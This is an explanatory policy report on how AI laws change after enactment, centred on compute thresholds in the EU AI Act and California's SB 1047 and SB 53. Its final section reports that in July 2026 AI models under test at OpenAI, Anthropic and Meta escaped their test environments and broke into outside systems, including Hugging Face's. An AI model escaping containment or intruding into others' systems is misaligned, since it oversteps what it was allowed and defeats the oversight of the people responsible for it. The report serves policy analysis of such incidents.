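# How AI rules change after enactment and how to design for it

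## The ways a rule changes after it is made

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) range from statutes to codes of conduct that companies sign voluntarily, and they keep changing after they are made. The European Union amended its AI Act before most of it applied, Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, and President Biden's executive order on AI lasted fifteen months. A law's reach can also change while its wording stays the same. It can come to cover fewer companies because computing got cheaper, or more because an agency starts interpreting an old phrase differently.

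### Legal instruments, from the hardest to undo to the easiest

Statutes are the hardest rules to change. In the United States, changing a federal statute takes a bill that passes both houses of Congress and gets the president's signature (or enough votes to override a veto), and the states follow much the same procedure with a governor. *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that the Constitution does not let a president repeal or amend a statute alone. In the EU, the elected European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopt and amend legislative acts together, normally on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The AI Act is a "regulation", which in the EU is a kind of legislative act, so it ranks with an American statute. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal affairs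 site, also calls statutes "sticky", because businesses reorganise around a new law and the people who run compliance acquire a stake in keeping it, even when it is poorly designed.

American federal agencies make regulations under power delegated by Congress, and these regulations bind like laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), an agency that wants to change or repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and publish a final rule. It must also be ready to defend its reasons in court. Congress can also strike down a recent regulation through a fast-track resolution signed by the president.

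The EU has two rough equivalents, which the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* describes. In a delegated act, the Commission can supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. It must first consult national experts, and then Parliament and the Council each have two months, which they can extend, to object. An objection from either stops the act. An implementing act only settles how member states apply a law uniformly and cannot alter the law itself. Committees of national experts examine the draft, and under the stricter of two procedures, a vote against it by experts from 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, blocks it. The Court of Justice can review both kinds of act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021). The delegated act matters more for AI because it allows the Commission to change a number in a law without a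 new law, provided the legislature decided in advance that the number was non-essential.

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. Any president can amend or revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, without consulting anyone. The EU has no close counterpart. According to EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law*, every EU act needs a legal basis in the treaties and must state its reasons.

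In guidance, an agency explains how it interprets the law or intends to use its powers. An American agency can usually withdraw guidance without any public procedure, and a new president can tell most agency heads to do so on the first day, though generally not the heads of independent agencies. In practice, guidance is about as easy to undo as an executive order. In the EU, the European Commission issues and revises its own guidelines. Those on general-purpose AI (models that can serve many different uses) are not binding, but the Commission says they reflect its interpretation of the AI Act and "will guide enforcement", so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

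A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and its drafters can rewrite it whenever the signatories agree. American versions are mostly commitments that companies publish and can revise themselves. The main EU example is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it, and it came out in July 2025. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, counts more than twenty signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

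The safeguards that make a regulation hard to undo also make it slow to update. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that American rulemaking has grown so burdensome that agencies fall back on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and leave regulators less accountable.

### Five kinds of change

A rule in any of these forms can change in five ways.

- Drift: the world changes and the text does not. The US minimum wage has no link to inflation, so it loses value as prices rise until Congress acts.
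- Reinterpretation: an agency or court changes what it says an unchanged text means. Congress made the equal-employment provisions of the 1964 Civil Rights Act weak on purpose, and officials and judges then read them so broadly that they became a strong affirmative action regime.
- Amendment or delay: someone with the power to do so rewrites the rule or postpones it. The British Parliament cut the powers of the House of Lords in 1911 and let in life peers in 1958.
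- Scope expansion: officials or litigants use the rule on people, products or purposes it did not first apply to. Corporations persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress had aimed at business trusts, to labour unions.
- Revocation: the body that made the rule withdraws it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows an order of 1992 that made federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

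*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) distinguishes two hidden forms of change, using the minimum wage and the Sherman Act as examples. In drift, people who like where things are heading "need only prevent the updating of existing rules". In conversion, someone has to actively turn an existing rule to a purpose beyond its original intent. Scope expansion is usually conversion, and so is reinterpretation by people who have a new goal.

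The distinction also raises the question of who gains if nothing is done, which a reader of legal texts would miss. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the example of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there. This changed the electoral system without a vote or any document recording the change.

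Mahoney and Thelen also try to predict which form of change will occur, based on whether defenders of the existing rule can easily block changes to it and how much discretion the people who apply it have. Their two further categories are layering, which puts new rules on top of old ones (as most amendments do), and displacement, which replaces the old rules with new ones.

| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion |
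|---|---|---|
| Change is easy to block | Layering | Drift |
| Change is hard to block | Displacement | Conversion |

The table gives tendencies at best. The minimum wage, for example, drifts even though it is a dollar figure that leaves officials almost no discretion. Hacker and his co-authors list conditions that fit this case better. They say drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to changes in its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update.

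A compute threshold in AI law, like a minimum wage, is a fixed number whose effect changes as conditions change. It triggers a legal duty when a developer trains a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, such as 10^25 or 10^26. Legislators use compute thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law draws the line differently. As of January 2025, most AI-specific thresholds were of this type, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The number stays the same while developers learn to get more from each operation, so the report recommends thresholds that governments can readily update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends the same for any legal definition of frontier AI.

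### Why AI makes the problem sharper

The difficulty of deciding when to regulate a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the argument, the harms are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects show only once people have deployed it widely and built it into social and economic life.

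Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but seldom read on to what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He recommended making reversible choices, keeping several options open, and building systems that work even if people get some things wrong. His advice was about technologies, but it also applies to the rules that govern them. A government that has to legislate before it knows much can at least make its mistakes easy to correct.

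Technology can also outrun governance and regulation, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). His earlier account, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes legal institutions as slowing down while technology accelerates, which leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

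The EU's AI Act had to change before it became law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its uses, so that software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. General-purpose models, which can underlie thousands of applications, had no obvious place in that design. Critics pointed out the gap within months, but negotiators took until December 2023 to agree on separate duties for the companies that make such models. Uuk, who helped shape those provisions at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, sees this as evidence that European lawmaking can adapt. But negotiators were adapting a draft. Once the Act was in force, a change of that size would have needed the whole legislative procedure again.

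Dickinson draws the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch. He argues that if legislatures cannot keep up, they should stop trying and leave new technology to general law on fraud, contract and liability for harm, which courts adapt case by case. An example from Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives this argument some support. An American rule requires long-haul truckers who stop to set out warning triangles by the road, which makes little sense for a truck with no driver. A rule against careless driving would not have become outdated in this way. But general law also changes as judges reinterpret it, often years after the harm. Dickinson would have courts do the updating, but his proposal leaves open whether they would do it in time.

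### Three tools and two tests

Legislators who expect a rule to become outdated can plan for that when they write it. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Frazier describes a plain version, in which the law expires, and a conditional one, in which legislators evaluate the law and then vote on whether to keep it. A mandated review is a legal duty to re-examine a rule at set times, with or without a duty to change it. For example, a House of Lords committee wanted the Food Standards Agency to review the legislation covering nanotechnology in food every three years. Adaptive rulemaking means making rules in planned stages and using evidence gathered between stages to revise them.

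The effect of each of these tools depends a good deal on the default outcome, which is what the law says will happen if the responsible body does nothing. With a sunset clause the rule expires, whereas most review duties leave the rule as it was, so drift continues.

Adaptive rulemaking often relies on delegated updating, in which the legislature lets another body change a stated part of a law. The legislature can choose the wrong part. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note on the bill, points out that the agency could therefore have exempted some expensive models but could not have covered the growing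 number that would cost less than $100 million to train.

That is a failure of accuracy. A rule is accurate if it still covers what its makers meant it to cover, and this is the first of two tests a changing rule has to pass. Favaretto Salvador (2026) similarly treats legal obsolescence as a failure caused by unanticipated change. One of his cases is California's old legal presumptions about who a child's father was, which the state eventually revised after paternity tests made them outdated.

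A change passes the second test, legitimacy, if the people who make it have the authority to do so, give their reasons, and let others contest it. The slow procedures for statutes and regulations exist largely to secure this legitimacy, and they also give companies some warning of changes. *Regulatory connection II* (Brownsword and Goodwin, 2012) describes a lasting tension between making rules flexible enough to adapt as a technology changes and making them predictable enough for people to know what is required of them.

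The two tests can conflict, as they do over the size threshold in the Commission's guidance of July 2025. The AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models but gives no figure for how large such a model must be. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the guidance set the threshold at more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Setting the figure in guidance is good for accuracy, because the Commission has technical staff and can replace the figure without reopening the Act. The Commission also plans to review the guidelines as experience and court rulings accumulate, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

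Contesting the figure is harder. If the Commission had set it by delegated act, Parliament and the Council would each have had at least two months to veto it. They have no such power over guidelines. The usual lawsuit to annul an EU act is not available against recommendations and opinions, and non-binding guidelines are in much the same position. The Commission did consult widely before publishing the guidelines, which partly makes up for this. A company that thinks the figure is too low can challenge it in court if the Commission fines the company, but only after going against the guidance. Someone who thinks the figure is so high that it lets risky models through has no fine to appeal.

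## Compute thresholds and why a fixed number stops fitting

The Commission's 10^23 and the 10^26 in California's vetoed bill both count the arithmetic operations in a training run. For a language model, developers estimate that count with a short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text (words or parts of words) it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the text through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the model's error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

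Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below 10^26, which would have required training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

The formula needs some adjustments for newer models. Many use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The formula also leaves out the operations used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and its successes shape further training. Someone who doesn't know a model's size can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length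 of the run.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer has to plan its computing budget before it starts training, so it can tell in advance whether a compute threshold will apply to it, which it could not do with a duty triggered by test results. Compute is also expensive, which keeps small developers below the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At that speed and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million.

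| Rule | Line | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties | Applies since August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
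| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025 |

Scholars were already arguing about these thresholds in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them, but only as a first filter. They argued that compute tracks capability well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should then use other evidence to decide what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. If governments kept using thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds over time and use other measures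 of risk as well.

Most of what has happened since supports Hooker's claim that a fixed compute threshold quickly goes out of date. The case for using a threshold as a filter holds up better, provided that somebody keeps adjusting it. Over time, a fixed threshold covers some models it should exclude and misses others it should cover, and moving it to correct one problem worsens the other.

### Too wide, as ordinary models grow

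Developers keep buying more and faster chips, so training runs that were once exceptional become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028.

They start with the world's total compute for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate averages a forecast based on chip supply (3.4-fold) with past growth (6.3-fold), giving the forecast three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models and other uses.

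Kumar and Manning next divide the training budget by model size. From 2017 to 2023, about 90% of each year's training compute went fairly consistently into models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% into the next factor of ten down, and so on. The resulting number of models depends heavily on the largest model's share of the budget, because a smaller share leaves room for more models near its size. In their worked example, each size band holds about 5 models if the largest takes half the budget and 56 if it takes 5%. Past years are only a rough guide to this share, so they draw it at random from between 5% and 50%, vary the other uncertain inputs too, and run the calculation 1,000 times.

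The medians are below, with the range that holds 90% of the runs in brackets. The counts are cumulative.

| Models above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of regulated models could be lower or higher than these counts. Some of the counted models will be available only in China, where neither EU nor American rules apply. However, companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own, and the forecast leaves them out. It also relies on a database of "notable" models, which misses many smaller ones.

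Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested it on.

A second forecast came out close to the first. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It starts from investment in the largest training run instead of total compute. Its 2030 projection ranges from 61 models if investment stalls at clusters costing about $30 billion to 528 if it reaches $1 trillion. But Epoch AI also built the database that Kumar and Manning used, so the two forecasts share many possible errors.

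### Too narrow, as algorithms improve

Developers also learn to get more from each operation, with better data, model designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, it will take C / 6^t after t years. For a capability that first took 10^26 operations, that means:

- about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year
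- about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years
- about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years

Such a capability drops below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. The estimate is uncertain, but a slower rate would mostly delay the drop. At threefold a year, it would take a little over two years.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders had typically overestimated Claude's training compute.

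*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. So Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out the later stages of training, which California's legal definition counts. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. The largest Claude models may well have taken more than 10^26, and his working guess for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, is 3 × 10^26.

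California's definition of a frontier model excludes any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. A company with one larger model still counts as a frontier developer, but it has to publish a report only with each new frontier model, not with its smaller models.

Kaplan's remark about outside estimates also weakens the two forecasts, because the database has only an estimate of training compute for many models. If the estimates for other companies are also too high, the forecasts overstate how many models have crossed 10^26. The threshold would then take longer to cover too many models, but it would already be missing some of those it was meant to cover.

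The same arithmetic worries people who want an international agreement to slow AI down, since several proposals rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that repeating Fable 5.0 with the methods of late 2026 would still take about 10^26 operations.

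### Up or down?

Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 would have to raise it tenfold every two years to keep covering about the same number of models. The forecast puts 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

Suppose the regulator instead wanted to keep covering the same capability. With sixfold gains a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 by the end of 2026. After two years, the two updated thresholds would differ by a factor of 360.

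Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on why the models are dangerous. If the worry is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that model remains dangerous even after better ones appear, so the threshold should fall as the capability takes less compute to reach. A lower threshold would soon cover many developers. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. If the worry is about new abilities that nobody has yet tested or built defences against, the threshold should stay near the largest models and rise with them. Kumar and Manning raise a version of this question but leave it open.

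Legislators have not always made clear what a threshold should track. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is a moving standard, but presumes that risk above a fixed amount of training compute. The Commission can change that amount by delegated act, and California has told a state department to review its definition every year. Without instructions on whether to follow capability or the number of models, an official updating a threshold has to make a political choice between lowering and raising it, which is a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy.

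### The dispute over 10^25

American politicians began arguing over this choice in October 2026, when the press obtained a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with some congressional offices. The draft would cover large developers' models starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected at once. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that compliance costs would weigh more on small firms than on well-funded laboratories, which could gain an advantage from rules meant to restrain them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns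 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, which reports his argument, compares the proposed threshold with roughly 10^27 operations for the leading models, a hundredfold gap.

Kaplan's disclosure four days later is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold gap. Some companies may have trained models with 10^27 operations, but Anthropic had advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that, so a threshold just below 10^27 would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of Anthropic's models than California's does. That weakens the idea that the company drafted the bill to burden its rivals, but doesn't refute it, since a large company can want a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more.

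Sacks has a better case on startups. In the forecasts, the number of models above 10^25 more than doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and a well-funded young company can afford $14 million of computing. Anthropic's proposal protects startups much more by covering only large developers than by setting a compute threshold. How long that protection lasts depends on how the law defines "large". A fixed dollar figure would cover more and more companies as the industry grew and prices rose, which is the gradual expansion that Sacks predicts.

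Anthropic's reply to its critics dealt with a different threshold, the level of harm that the draft used to define the risks it covered. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended that level, which Anthropic had copied from California law, but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises his statement.

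That concession was a response to people who thought the bill was too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates believed the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, agreed with them that the harm threshold was too high. He also wrote that people worried about AI usually want lower thresholds, while industry wants higher ones. Sacks's objection to the compute threshold fits that pattern, though Anthropic, itself part of the industry, had proposed the lower number.

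### Other triggers

Several measures could replace or supplement compute. The table compares them by whether a developer can know beforehand that a duty will apply, whether outsiders can check the measure, and how soon it would go out of date.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check? | How soon it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | Yes | Roughly, from hardware | Within about two years, in both directions |
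| Compute relative to the largest model | Yes, if a regulator publishes the current figure | Only if developers disclose their largest runs | Slowly by number of models, fast by capability |
| Capability tests | No, though developers can forecast | Yes, with access to the model | When models master the tests |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Not without the developer's data | As later training stages matter more |
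| Cost of the training run | Yes | With access to accounts | Fast, as a given capability gets cheaper |
| The company's revenue or AI spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | More slowly, if someone updates the figure |

Under Kumar and Manning's version of a relative threshold, a regulator would work in short periods, such as three months, and cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest that existed when the period began. They expect this to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028 (the 90% range for individual years runs from 6 to 35), and an agency could plan its staffing around that. But the rule would stop covering each generation of models as the next one grew, even if the older capability remained dangerous and had become cheap to reproduce. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders'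 estimates have been poor.

Capability tests measure what legislators care about, and they cover efficient small models that a compute threshold would miss. Their main weakness is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a test can't trigger duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries, and a developer hoping for an exemption has a reason not to try very hard. If the law had no other filter, every small developer would have to pay for tests just to prove it was exempt.

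Pretraining loss is a newer candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better prediction. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return. Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds, and Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. Both had voluntary limits in mind, but a legislature would first need a way to make companies report the numbers honestly.

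How well a threshold based on money holds up depends on what it counts. The cost of training a model to a given capability falls every year, so a threshold based on that cost becomes too narrow, as SB 1047's $100 million condition would have. Total company spending has risen steeply. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a pace that matches the 2023 total about every four days. The same article estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. The largest companies would now easily exceed a spending threshold set in 2023 to cover only them, though it could still separate them from most startups.

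*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating the company instead of the model and suggests spending on AI research and development as a trigger. A large developer would then have duties for everything it does, including work on models it never releases, and could not escape them by training a more efficient model. An agency can also check a company's accounts more easily than its training runs. The approach would miss a small company that built something dangerous on a small budget, which becomes more likely with each year of algorithmic progress. Revenue alone is a worse measure than spending, because a well-funded laboratory can do frontier research for years before it sells anything.

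Legislators can also combine measures, joining them with "and" or "or". If a model has to meet every condition, as under SB 1047, failing any one exempts it, so the rule becomes too narrow as soon as one condition does. If meeting any one condition is enough, the rule misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Anthropic's proposal uses "and" in a more promising way, by pairing a low compute threshold, which will keep covering efficient models for longer, with a company-size test that exempts small firms.

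Heim and Koessler suggest doing this in stages, with compute as the first filter. Compute would determine which developers have to notify a regulator and test their models, and the test results would determine who needs stricter safeguards. Developers could still plan ahead, and those with harmless models above the threshold would have to do little beyond testing them. But models below the threshold would not be tested, so the regulator would still have to lower it as algorithms improved, which would require more developers to test each year.

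## California's SB 53 and the incidents it did not cover

California's threshold of 10^26 comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law relies mostly on disclosure. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer", and it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million.

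In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. SB 53 did not require anyone to report this because the law's definition of an incident did not cover it. The yearly review meant to keep the law up to date covers the definitions of who has to comply, but not the definition of an incident.

### Three designs for updating the law

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and across their drafts he tried three ways to keep their scope current. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have had the Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. According to a California Legislature digest, the agency would have had to issue new regulations every year, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed its deadline, the original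 threshold of 10^26 would have applied until it acted.

The agency could not have changed the bill's $100 million cost condition, which would have become too narrow as training costs fell. The bill would also have raised the figure each year in line with consumer prices, narrowing the condition slightly further.

An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have let California's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The Attorney General could have replaced compute with another measure, such as a model's capabilities or the developer's resources. But if small developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose catastrophic risks, the Attorney General would have had to take a proposal to the Legislature, because regulating them would have required a new law.

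The enacted version, Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, gives the job to the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own technology projects. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions, but the Legislature does not have to respond.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 text | SB 53 as enacted |
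|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| What they can do | Set the compute threshold | Redefine "large developer", including by a new measure | Recommend new definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" |
| Must they act every year? | Yes | No | Yes, but only by reporting |
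| What needs a new law | Changing the cost condition | Covering small developers or those behind the frontier | Any change |
| Default outcome | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays |

All three designs have the same default outcome, but they differ in how many people must agree before the number changes. Changing it required the agreement of an agency and a board under SB 1047, and of one elected official under the July text. Under the enacted law, changing it requires a new statute, as it would without an updating clause.

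### Why the Attorney General lost the power

The September analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Removing the Attorney General's power is one of them, and the analysis gives no separate reason for it.

The likely reason is opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. In a July letter, they objected to letting bodies outside the Legislature, "particularly ones without subject matter expertise", redefine the law's scope without enough public input or oversight. They also complained that the power was tied to a developer's size instead of a model's risk, and that the Attorney General did not have to review the evidence each year. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better.

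The groups' point about legitimacy has some force. Only the Attorney General could ask a court to fine companies under the bill, so the same office would have decided whom the law covered and sought penalties from them. But the letter's phrase "unfettered authority" overstates the problem, since the draft required consultation and left small developers to the Legislature. The groups also predicted that a compute threshold would soon become obsolete and force the state to change the law again. Removing the Attorney General's power to decide coverage meant that every such change would need a new bill.

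SB 53 had a weaker way of keeping pace with the technology than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year before he signed SB 53. That is odd given his reasons for the veto. He objected that SB 1047 looked only at the largest models, and he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

The Legislature was entitled to make the change, but it left little time to contest it. The amendments date from 5 September 2025, and the committee heard the bill on 11 September. The committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The business groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

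### What the Department has to weigh

The statute gives the Department of Technology five things to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it
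- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three favour compute over capability tests, so the Department will find it hard to recommend tests even if they track danger better.

The statute also specifies what each definition should cover. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations, so the Department might have to recommend a lower threshold, or a second test alongside compute, to cover such models. This is despite the statutory aim, which seems to call for raising the threshold as the largest models grow.

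The duty to align with federal law could matter more than the rest. If Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill and left state laws in force, the Department would have a strong reason to recommend the same threshold. The July 2025 text required the Attorney General only to take federal thresholds into account.

Early commentary on SB 53 focused on its 10^26 threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded it, and that more efficient training could produce riskier models below it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supported the law but warned that a static threshold would become a worse measure of the capability it was meant to capture. It also doubted that the Department could persuade the Legislature to keep updating the threshold. Both were right about the threshold,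 but the law's first public failure did not involve it.

### The incidents of 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it.

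Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials agreed the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Pho also reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have signed the original bill. By November the governor's office had counted dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

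### Why the law did not apply

Two parts of SB 53 could have excluded these incidents. The first is the compute threshold. Companies must report only incidents that involve their frontier models, so they do not have to report an incident with a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if they have trained larger ones. (The law encourages them to report those incidents anyway.) Published accounts of the July incident do not give the training compute of the two OpenAI models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold, so the threshold may have excluded some of Anthropic's incidents.

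The definition of a critical safety incident also excluded the July incident, regardless of the models' size. Amendments in September 2025 had narrowed three of the definition's four main categories.

| July 2025 text | Enacted text |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its parameters) without permission | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The same |
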